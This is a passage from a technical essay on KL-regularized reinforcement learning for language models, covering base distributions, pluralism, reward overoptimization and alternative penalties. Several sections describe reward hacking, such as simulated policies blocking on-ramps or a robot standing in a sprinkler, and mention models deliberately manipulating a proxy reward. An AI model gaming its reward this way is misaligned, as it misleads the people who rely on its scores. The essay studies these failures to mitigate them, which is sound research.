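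*Poly-EPO* (2026) applies set-level rewards to reasoning language models. *SPIRAL* (2026) gives each answer credit equal to the average value of the sets it belongs to. If three draws in the example come out A, A and B, the pair of As is worth 0.6 and each mixed pair is worth 1. B therefore gets a credit of 1 and each A gets 0.8, so training shifts probability toward B, which was underrepresented in the draws. Training on the two-draw objective would lead to the 60/40 mixture without a base distribution or KL penalty.

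Independent draws still can't do better than 76%. To reach 100%, the model has to write both answers in one response. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this by rewarding each correct answer in a list of distinct ones. On a medical dataset, the model scored 0.79 on their measure of how many correct diagnoses a set contained, against 0.62 for independent samples from a model trained to give one diagnosis. But its first diagnosis was right only 42% of the time, against 50% for the single-answer model. On programming problems, first-answer accuracy instead rose from 29% to 49%, and the model used less than half as many tokens.

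In one version the model also states its confidence in each item. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, it listed tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. A doctor can use that list, whereas a model that sampled from the same beliefs would tell 30% of doctors only "bronchitis". If the whole list counts as the answer, the linearity argument applies to lists, and the best model can give the same list every time.

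### Fairness, opponents and exploration

Always giving A satisfies the most users in a single draw, but the 40% who like B never get what they want. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when slightly more than half of the evaluators prefer one answer, RLHF without a KL penalty always gives that answer, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result. Random dictatorship avoids both problems by picking an evaluator at random and giving that person's favourite answer. In the example it satisfies 52% of users instead of 60%, but it gives each group's favourite in proportion to the group's size. Kim and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons, the usual data for RLHF, can't reveal those proportions in general, because populations with different favourites can produce identical comparisons.

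Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, instead favour a voting rule that gives probability 1 to any answer a majority prefers to every alternative. It would always give A. The rule randomizes when majority preferences form a cycle, such as red over blue, blue over green and green over red. They add that a KL penalty softens arbitrary choices in such cases only by pulling the model toward a pretrained model that isn't necessarily aligned.

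The case for a lottery is stronger when something is scarce. If two patients need one kidney equally, many people think a coin toss is fairer than choosing one of them. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that a lottery respects the claim of the person who loses, by giving them a chance. It also warns that when many decision-makers keep choosing the same candidates, they never learn about the others. But most answers aren't scarce, since giving A to one user doesn't stop another from getting B. And where a lottery is fair, people's claims should set its odds, so two patients with equal claims should each have a 50% chance, whatever probabilities the base model assigns.

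Unpredictability also helps against an opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose strategy the opponent can learn should choose at random, giving each move a one-third chance. The linearity argument doesn't apply, because the value of a move depends on the player's whole strategy. As with the coin flip, the KL-regularized optimum keeps the base model's odds when the rewards are equal, so it would play each move equally often only if the base model happened to do so already. If the base model plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, an opponent who notices can play paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter.

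The remaining reason to randomize is exploration. Someone who always orders the best dish they know will never find a better one, so ordering at random sometimes helps over many visits, though not on the last. This is a good reason for variety during training, but not in a finished model that no longer learns from its answers. Icard adds that an agent with unlimited time to think could plan its experiments without randomizing. He accepts randomizing when the agent can't work out anything better before it has to act, or when its memory is limited.

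### Mirroring the spread of human opinion

A more ambitious reason to want a distribution is that it could reflect how people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. The most direct use is simulation, such as testing a survey before giving it to people. They also defend pluralism more broadly, arguing that training on average preferences treats disagreement as noise, that many societies value a range of views for its own sake, and that exposure to different ideas improves deliberation.

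These broader reasons give little support to random answers. A user who asks about a contested moral question would still see only one view drawn from the population. Sorensen and colleagues use a separate term, Overton pluralism, for presenting all the reasonable answers, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this. Sorensen and colleagues also call a model steerable if it can answer from a perspective the user specifies. They acknowledge that proportional sampling would often repeat harmful views that are common, that randomness is unwelcome in settings like customer support, and that a general chatbot has no obvious population to match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers state whose judgments define success.

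Someone who does want proportional answers might hope that the KL penalty will provide them, since pretraining teaches a model to reproduce what people write. Sorensen and colleagues found some support for this. On questions from international opinion surveys, base models matched Americans' answers more closely than their fine-tuned versions did. But the base models were still farther from the Americans than Japanese respondents were. Their distances ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.26 for the Japanese respondents.

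Even that resemblance may partly come from how the models were tested. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. The models tended to pick whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over every order of the options, the base models' answers became nearly uniform, even on questions where almost everyone in the population gives the same answer. On average, these answers were no closer to the census results than to a uniform distribution. The base models seemed to represent some groups better than others mainly because those groups' own answers were closer to uniform.

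Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided the labels by having models answer in free text, as if in an interview. Base models again came closer to human opinion than their fine-tuned versions, on 59 questions about economics. They usually beat a uniform guess on a measure that gives credit for near misses. On a stricter measure, the share of probability placed on the wrong options, they beat it in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

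In the same experiment, asking the model directly was a better way to find out what people think than sampling its answers. For the largest model tested, sampling put 27% of the probability on the wrong options with the base version and 43% with the fine-tuned version. Asking the fine-tuned version to estimate the percentages reduced the error to 19%. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) similarly distinguishes the distribution a model can describe from the one its answers follow. A model can therefore tell a user how opinion is divided without varying its own answers to match.

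The KL-regularized optimum would usually miss the population's proportions even if the base model matched them. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and a Bradley-Terry reward model learns this accurately. With β = 1, the optimum multiplies the base odds of A against B by 1.5. If the base model already gives A 60% of the time, the optimum gives it 69% of the time, because both the base model and the reward include the majority's preference. It gives A 60% of the time only if the base model is split evenly. A developer who wants a particular distribution can train for it directly, as *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) does with data from many tasks where answers vary. In 9 of 15 comparisons, its models were better calibrated than both the pretrained models and the usual fine-tuned ones.

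## What makes a base distribution worth staying near

When two answers have the same reward, the KL-regularized optimum keeps their relative odds from the base distribution. Anyone who wants the optimum for its own sake must therefore want those odds, and whether they are worth wanting depends on their source. A developer could take them from raw pretraining text, a model fine-tuned on good examples, a trusted person's behaviour, or the previous checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in the same training run.

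### Four candidates

The case for the pretrained model rests mostly on fluency. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) explain in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* that there is usually no correct text to compare a model's free writing with, so researchers came to use the pretrained model as the standard. Training on reward alone had often produced incoherent texts that scored well. A pretrained model also has broad knowledge, but it learned popular errors and slurs from the same pages. Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias, harmfulness and dishonesty among the faults that models pick up from their training data. The KL penalty for a given divergence is the same whether the model moves away from a falsehood or from good grammar.

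Developers now more often use a supervised fine-tuned model as the base. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the typical base as a frozen snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, such a model has learned to follow instructions and has a prior over reasonable responses. Its norms come from people who wrote or chose examples for this purpose, which makes it better worth staying near than a model of web text. But it also copies those people's habits, about as often as they occur in the examples. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified planning task, where a fully fine-tuned model takes each next step exactly as often as the demonstrations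 did from the same position with the same goal. If a fifth of those demonstrations take a clumsy detour, the model takes it a fifth of the time.

Unlike either model, a trusted person has a record of acting in the world without causing a disaster. They also follow norms that nobody thought to write into a reward. For example, a human assistant who has to free up a colleague's afternoon wouldn't tell clients that the colleague had died, even if nobody had forbidden it. The main drawback is that people's abilities are limited. The optimum can partly overcome this by making a person's rare best work common. But a solution that the person would find once in a billion attempts needs a reward about 21β above the rest to reach a probability of one half, and one they would never find stays at probability zero. Developers also can't look up a person's probabilities as they can a model's, so they have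 to train a model on the person's recorded behaviour, and that model may imitate the person imperfectly.

The previous checkpoint is the hardest to justify as a standard of good behaviour. In its favour, nothing has visibly gone wrong in training so far, but it keeps whatever the model has already learned from mistakes in the reward. Developers use it because it keeps each stage of training close to the one before.

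### Faults that survive in the optimum

Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time, and an accurate reward puts that answer 5β below all the others. Its probability under the optimum is

0.01 × exp(−5) / (0.99 + 0.01 × exp(−5)) ≈ 0.000068

or 68 in a million. This is about 150 times rarer than before, but a model that answers the prompt 10,000 times still has roughly an even chance of giving the harmful answer at least once. Getting the rate down to one in a billion takes a gap of about 16β, and no finite gap gets it to zero. As the answer's probability approaches zero, the KL saving from restoring a little of it grows without limit per unit of probability, while the loss of reward stays at 5β. The objective is therefore always higher with a little of the harmful answer than with none.

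A small β makes the remainder negligible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on an openly released reasoning model, lists a KL coefficient of 0.001 for one training run. At that value, the gap between rewards of 0 and 1 would be 1,000β. But the penalty would then preserve little else about the base, since even a reward difference of 0.01 would change the odds between two answers by a factor of 22,000.

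A hard filter removes the harmful answer without this side effect. Khalifa and colleagues define b(y) as 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest, and aim for

p(y) = π0(y) b(y) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model that never curses, from the Bayesian argument, is an example. Khalifa and colleagues show that this is the closest distribution to the base, in KL divergence, that contains only acceptable answers. In the example, the harmful answer disappears and every other answer becomes about 1% likelier, at a divergence of just 0.01 nats. If the other answers all have the same reward, the filtered distribution scores only 0.000068β below the optimum. The objective is thus almost indifferent between leaving the last 68 in a million and removing them, and few people who thought the answer seriously harmful would share that indifference.

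The filter depends on a classifier that recognizes harmful answers. If the classifier misses one in a hundred of them, about 101 in a million answers will still be harmful, which is more than with the accurate reward above. A finite penalty based on the same classifier would miss them too, so these misses are a reason to improve the classifier and don't favour the softer method.

Filtering also can't correct a fault in the overall pattern of outputs. Suppose 20% of a base model's short biographies of scientists are about women, and a developer wants 50%. No single biography is faulty, so a filter has nothing to remove, and a reward that scores them all equally leaves the share at 20%. Khalifa and colleagues instead specify the desired share and look for the distribution closest to the base model that has it. The solution has the same exponential form as the KL-regularized optimum, with ln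 4, about 1.39, added to the exponent for each biography of a woman. The size of that bonus depends on how far the base model's share is from the target, so the developer has to measure that share first.

### When the base holds back learning

A base can also be too narrow to be useful. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a simulated hand learned to open a door while staying close to a base fitted to 25 successful demonstrations. Bases of the usual kind had low variance even in positions that no demonstration had covered. For the Gaussian distributions used, part of the KL divergence equals the squared distance between the hand's average action and the base's, divided by twice the base's variance. Making the base's standard deviation ten times smaller multiplies this part by 100, so where the variance is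 wrongly low, the hand incurs a very large penalty for correcting a bad action.

To isolate the cause, Rudner and colleagues varied only how uncertain each base was. The bases all had the same average actions, which alone opened the door about 80% of the time. With standard neural-network estimates of uncertainty, the trained hand succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With a base that became less certain away from the demonstrations, it succeeded nearly every time. Language models choose from a fixed set of tokens, so the penalty doesn't become extremely large in quite the same way. But a model fine-tuned on a few examples could also be overconfident on prompts unlike those examples.

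Wang, Shen and colleagues studied a case closer to language models. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find paths through a network of 100 points. It first learned from example paths and then from a reward of 1 for each valid path. At the end of training with a KL penalty, every next step has either zero probability or a probability proportional to

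base probability × exp(p/β)

where p is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path. Since p can't exceed 1, training can improve a good step's odds against a useless one by a factor of at most exp(1/β). With β = 1, if the base takes the only good step 1% of the time and a useless one the other 99%, the trained model still takes the good step only 2.7% of the time.

Wang, Shen and colleagues call the penalty double-edged because it keeps good but unusual steps from disappearing but also from becoming common. In their experiments, a stronger penalty preserved more distinct paths but lowered accuracy on the training problems. They suggest this trade-off explains why some researchers find that the penalty helps and others that it hurts, with the penalty helping when the base is already capable. This fits what NVIDIA's researchers report in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). They kept a small penalty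 when others were dropping it, and noted that the others had often started from models without any supervised fine-tuning, while their own model could already reason coherently.

### Moving the base

NVIDIA's researchers found that a fixed base eventually hindered training, even with a capable starting model, because the KL term came to dominate and the updates shrank. They replaced the base with a recent checkpoint, particularly when test scores fell or stopped rising, and the model kept improving. In the run described in *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers replaced the base every 400 steps.

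Two rounds with the same reward have the same optimum as one round with half the β, as the discussion of Bayesian updating noted. More generally, if each round reaches its optimum, then after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_{k−1}(y) exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π0(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

which is the optimum of a single round with coefficient β/k. The table follows two answers through this process. The first is the harmful answer from above. The second is a bad answer that the base gives once in a million times and that a faulty reward puts β above the rest.

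| Rounds | Equivalent coefficient | Harmful answer, reward 5β too low to compete | Bad answer, reward β above the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | base model | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 1 | β | 68 in a million | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | β/2 | 0.46 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| 10 | β/10 | negligible | 2.2% |
| 20 | β/20 | negligible | 99.8% |

Resets therefore help remove faults that the reward penalizes, but they also let a small error in the reward come to dominate the model's behaviour. In each round, the penalty applies only to the distance from the latest base, so nothing limits the total distance from the original one. To keep the original amount of restraint over k rounds, a developer needs a penalty coefficient k times as large.

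Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, reset the base in order to escape the original one. They judge a base by how often it already produces a best answer. In one case they construct, the base needs at most six tries on average to produce one, yet a standard training method drives the probability of the best answer close to zero even as average reward rises, and then takes exponentially long to recover. A penalty toward the original base doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak for the model to get near the maximum reward. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round and the model can still reach the maximum. Huang and colleagues thus treat closeness to the base entirely as an aid to training.

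Real runs don't reach the exact optimum in each round, so resetting can do more than weaken the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the same β/k result. But when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, no fixed coefficient matched resets. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a well-tuned fixed penalty. Ackermann and colleagues think that long rounds steer the model toward answers that the reward model scores more accurately. On a more general set of instructions, however, resets did better than a fixed penalty at only one of three model sizes.

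### The argument from ordinary conduct

A fixed base of human behaviour might preserve evidence of safety that resets discard. People have performed ordinary actions an enormous number of times without destroying the world, whereas a new strategy has no such record and may be harmful in a way that the reward misses. On this view, an agent should depart only so far from ordinary conduct. Quantilizers depend on a similar idea.

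One reply is that ordinary conduct matters only as evidence about what is safe. If we somehow knew that all the consequences of a common way and an untried way of doing a task were equally good, it is hard to see what would be lost by choosing the untried one. This reply also covers conventions. There is good reason to drive on the side of the road that everyone else uses because people crash otherwise, and an accurate reward would take crashes into account. It would also take into account the value of acting in ways that other people can predict and object to.

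The reply seems right, but ordinary conduct still matters a lot in practice, because nobody knows all the consequences of an untried action. How much it matters depends on its track record. If a person has done 10,000 independent tasks without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that their disaster rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Humanity's record is far longer, but it comes from people acting separately and at human speed, usually where others could stop them. A million copies of a model selling on a rumour at the same moment could start a crash, even though one investor doing so does little harm.

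The record also concerns what people do, which differs from what they write. Murder is far more common in novels than in most neighbourhoods, and people rarely write down the times they considered a risky shortcut and decided against it. So the argument supports staying near a trusted demonstrator much more strongly than staying near a pretrained model. A supervised fine-tune falls somewhere in between, because its examples show what people consider a good answer, but often nobody has acted on those answers to see what happens.

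Even with a good demonstrator, KL divergence is a crude way to defer to ordinary conduct, because it measures only how unusual a choice is. An unusual joke and an unusual bank transfer receive the same penalty if they are equally improbable under the base. If we value ordinary conduct as evidence of safety, the penalty should be large when an unfamiliar action could do irreversible harm and small when someone can check the result before anything depends on it.

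## The penalty as a hedge against a wrong reward

The argument from ordinary conduct depended on nobody knowing what an untried action would do. Most developers justify the KL penalty with a narrower worry, that the reward is wrong about some answers and training will lead the model to those answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty this way. If this is the reason for the penalty, its right size depends on how wrong the reward is likely to be.

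### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy reward is a measure used as a target. Raising it a little usually raises the true reward too, which is why the designers chose it. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Not every error in a proxy leads to a fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise. Selecting answers with high scores then partly selects for lucky noise, so the true reward rises by less than the proxy does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where both are normally distributed. For each unit of proxy reward, the true reward rises by

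Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The other half is illusory, but the true reward never goes down.

The true reward falls only when the proxy has a worse kind of error. A reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think that errors like this, on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, caused most of the decline they measured. A proxy can also reward a side effect of quality. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative. Finally, a capable enough model could manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones, so their curves may not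 describe current models well.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings to trace the whole process would have cost too much. They called this model's scores the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold reward.

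They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats from the base, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

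The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Overshooting the peak slightly therefore loses little, but continuing to optimize eventually makes the model worse than the base model.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A larger language model hardly moved the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

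The gold model stands in for people's ratings, so these experiments leave out errors in those ratings. If raters reward answers that merely look right, the real quality of the answers peaks earlier than the gold model's score does.

### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, training settled at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence did not measurably improve. They compare the effect to stopping the run early. The penalized models also had higher proxy scores at a given divergence, so the proxy overstated their quality by more. The researchers caution that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

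If the result holds generally, the penalty helps by limiting how far the model moves from the reference model, and the KL-regularized optimum is no better than a model we stop training at the same distance. That would weaken the case for wanting this optimum for its own sake, but it is roughly what we should expect if the penalty is a hedge.

The formula for the optimum shows why the penalty is only a hedge. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for diffusion models (used in many image generators), considers two outputs with the same base probability. If the proxy scores the worse output higher, the optimum makes that output more likely than the better one for every positive β. Wang and colleagues accordingly call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing it. They also point to large training runs that succeeded without a penalty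 when the rewards came from fixed rules. Those results fit this view of the penalty if rule-based rewards have fewer errors to exploit.

If the KL penalty is a hedge, another hedge should also be able to replace it. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with gradient regularization, which discourages large training gradients and doesn't refer to a base model. For a 3-billion-parameter model, RLHF with the KL penalty raised the score from 26% to 53%, whereas training with no regularization usually gave only a modest improvement. Gradient regularization generally did better than the KL penalty, especially when the reward model was weak. Much of the protection therefore doesn't seem to depend on staying close to the base model.

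### How far the data allow a model to move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, recently extended this work by asking how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of at most K nats. A share p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain in average true reward is at most

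σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K explains the square root in the earlier curves. A standard inequality relating averages to KL divergence shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K), so doubling the bound takes four times the divergence.

The part with M arises because the comparisons cover few of the possible answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the developer has learned nothing about the rest. The best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, so a larger K doesn't help once it passes ln(1 + 2pM). That limit is 7.6 nats with 1,000 relevant comparisons and 14.5 with a million. A thousand times more data therefore less than doubles the justified divergence and raises the attainable gain by about 38%.

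To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. A curve in √(ln M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, though for the smallest proxy a curve in ln M fit almost as well. The results were similar with best-of-n sampling and with an estimate of the KL-regularized optimum made by reweighting base-model answers. The researchers haven't yet tested the law with human preferences or with models trained by reinforcement learning.

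In their theoretical construction, the gain levels off when K is too large but never falls, because their proxy is the average true reward of each answer given the comparisons. Maximizing an accurate average can't lower the expected true reward, however far the model moves. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw must therefore come from reward models that overrate some answers, not just from uncertainty about them. A developer who cares only about the expected result could freely maximize a reward model that scored unfamiliar answers correctly on average, so uncertainty about the reward isn't by itself a reason for a penalty.

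### A guarantee from correlation

Real reward models don't come with that assurance. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a weaker assumption, that people trust a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. The paper calls a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. (In this part, r stands for the correlation rather than the reward.) This definition doesn't limit how wrong the proxy may be about behaviour that the base policy never shows. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a model optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

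Their main theorem uses the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another:

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π0(y) − 1

Measure each reward's gain over the base in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

provided that the new model never does anything to which the base gives zero probability.

For the proof, we scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base, and consider the quantity "proxy minus r times true". Under the base, its average is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base to another distribution changes a quantity's average by at most √(variance × χ²), where the variance is taken under the base. The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the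 theorem.

If σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base, the best guarantee comes from maximizing

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

The correlation r thus determines the weight on the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the guaranteed gain can't exceed √χ² times a factor that rises with r.

| Correlation r | Penalty weight σ√(1 − r²) | Largest guaranteed gain, as a multiple of √χ² |
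| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.87σ | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.44σ | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.14σ | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

This hedge vanishes as the proxy becomes perfect, but slowly. Reducing the weight to 0.1σ takes a correlation of about 0.995. So even a developer who agrees that the penalty is only a hedge can have good reason to keep a substantial one for a very good reward model.

The three-answer example shows how much the correlation r matters. Suppose the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C are only a proxy. The KL-regularized optimum with β = 1 raises the proxy by 0.84 standard deviations at a χ² of 0.78, while always answering C raises it by 2.24 at a χ² of 9. If r is 0.5, the optimum guarantees a true gain of 0.15 standard deviations, but the bound for always answering C is −0.72, so that model might be worse than the base. If r is 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.51 for the optimum and 1.03 for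 always answering C, which is then the better choice.

The theorem has two practical limits. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee never rises above zero. A developer also can't calculate the correlation r without knowing the true reward on at least a sample of base behaviour.

### Five tests

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the policy controls some of the cars and the proxy is average speed. Optimizing average speed led those cars to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while everyone on the ramps waited. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits some of the political consequences of lockdowns. In a diabetes simulator, the policy gives patients insulin and the proxy gives more weight to saving money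 on insulin than to the patient's health. The RLHF test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the fifth setting, a toy world, a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

Each number below is the median true reward over five runs, using each method's best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

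| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on visited states and actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

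Without a penalty, training made every policy worse than its base, often much worse. In RLHF, the KL penalty turned a loss of 7.21 into a gain of 0.44. The chi-squared penalty gained 0.57, but that difference is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, so this test is only weak evidence for preferring the chi-squared penalty. The researchers picked each penalty weight using the true reward, so the scores show what a well-chosen penalty can do, and a developer without that information might do worse.

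### Visited states and rare answers

The last column differs from the two before it because a penalty on actions compares only what the policies do in each situation, whereas a penalty on visited states also compares the situations they end up in. For the insulin policy, a slightly smaller dose than usual is a small change at any one moment, but repeated small changes can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalties on actions failed to improve on the base policy there, while the penalty on visited states and actions cut the loss by about a third. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers once, but they differ when a model acts over many steps, as it does when it uses tools.

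KL and chi-squared divergence differ in how heavily they penalize answers that are rare under the base model. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the new model than under the base model, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. Suppose the new model gives some answer 1% of the time. If the base model gives it once in 100,000 times, the ratio is 1,000, and the answer adds about 0.07 to the KL divergence and 10 to the chi-squared divergence. If the base model gives it once in a billion times, the answer adds about 0.16 to the KL divergence and 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence. Making the answer 10,000 times rarer under the base model only slightly more than doubles its KL penalty, which is strange because the reward model has learned almost nothing about such rare answers.

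Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reach the same view from the statistics of reward models in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They show that if a reward model's typical error on the base model's answers is ε, its average error on a new model's answers is at most about ε√(1 + χ²), so the chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to new behaviour. They add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which limits the factor by which any answer's probability can grow to roughly 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the rewards. The KL penalty alone allows a factor of up to exp(R/β). With R/β = 10, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. The chi-squared penalty therefore acts as a kind of probability cap, which quantilizers impose directly.

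In one of the paper's examples, a base model gives a safe answer half the time and each of two rare answers once in 200 times. The safe answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and every other answer is worth 0. The developer knows all of this except which rare answer is worth 1. There is about a 13% chance that none of 100 comparisons includes either rare answer, and then the reward model may well favour the wrong one. If it does, and β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.20, less than the base model's 0.255. With the added chi-squared penalty, the model gives that answer only 3% of the time and earns 0.47. A larger β can raise the KL-regularized model's reward, but only to about 0.42.

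Huang, Zhan and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They compared direct preference optimization, which uses the KL penalty, with a version that includes the chi-squared term.

| β | Passes over the data | KL only, win rate | With chi-squared term, win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
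| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The two methods perform about equally well at the usual setting (top row). The chi-squared term mainly protects against training too long or setting β too low.

In the same analysis, the best β is proportional to the reward model's typical error ε, because too large a β keeps the model from reaching good answers and too small a β lets it exploit the reward model's errors. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the data halves the best β. With unlimited data, the best β goes to zero, as the weight did when the correlation reached 1.

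### An imagined adversary

These results make the KL penalty look like a rough substitute for a better hedge. But there is one kind of error against which the KL-regularized optimum is exactly the right response. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) describe a game in which a model chooses its probabilities and an adversary then lowers the reward r(y) of each answer by an amount Δ(y), which may be negative. The adversary is free to choose any amounts that satisfy

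Σ π0(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

The adversary must therefore usually raise some rewards to lower others. Its most damaging choice is Δ(y) = β ln[π(y)/π0(y)], which lowers the model's average reward by β KL(π, π0). The KL-regularized objective is thus the model's worst-case average reward, and the KL-regularized optimum is the model for which this is highest.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, the adversary does the following to the optimum:

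| Answer | Reward | Adversary's reduction | Reward left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −0.77 | 0.77 |
| B | 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| C | 2 | 1.23 | 0.77 |

After the adversary changes the rewards, all three answers are equally good, so the model has nothing to gain by changing its probabilities. If the model always answered C, the adversary could lower the reward of 2 by 2.30, leaving −0.30. The base model is guaranteed 0.50. These are the net scores from the original worked example, and ranking the base model higher makes sense if the reward for C might be a large mistake.

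If the penalty is a hedge against a wrong reward, β reflects how large an error the developer fears, so a developer who fears none should set β to zero.

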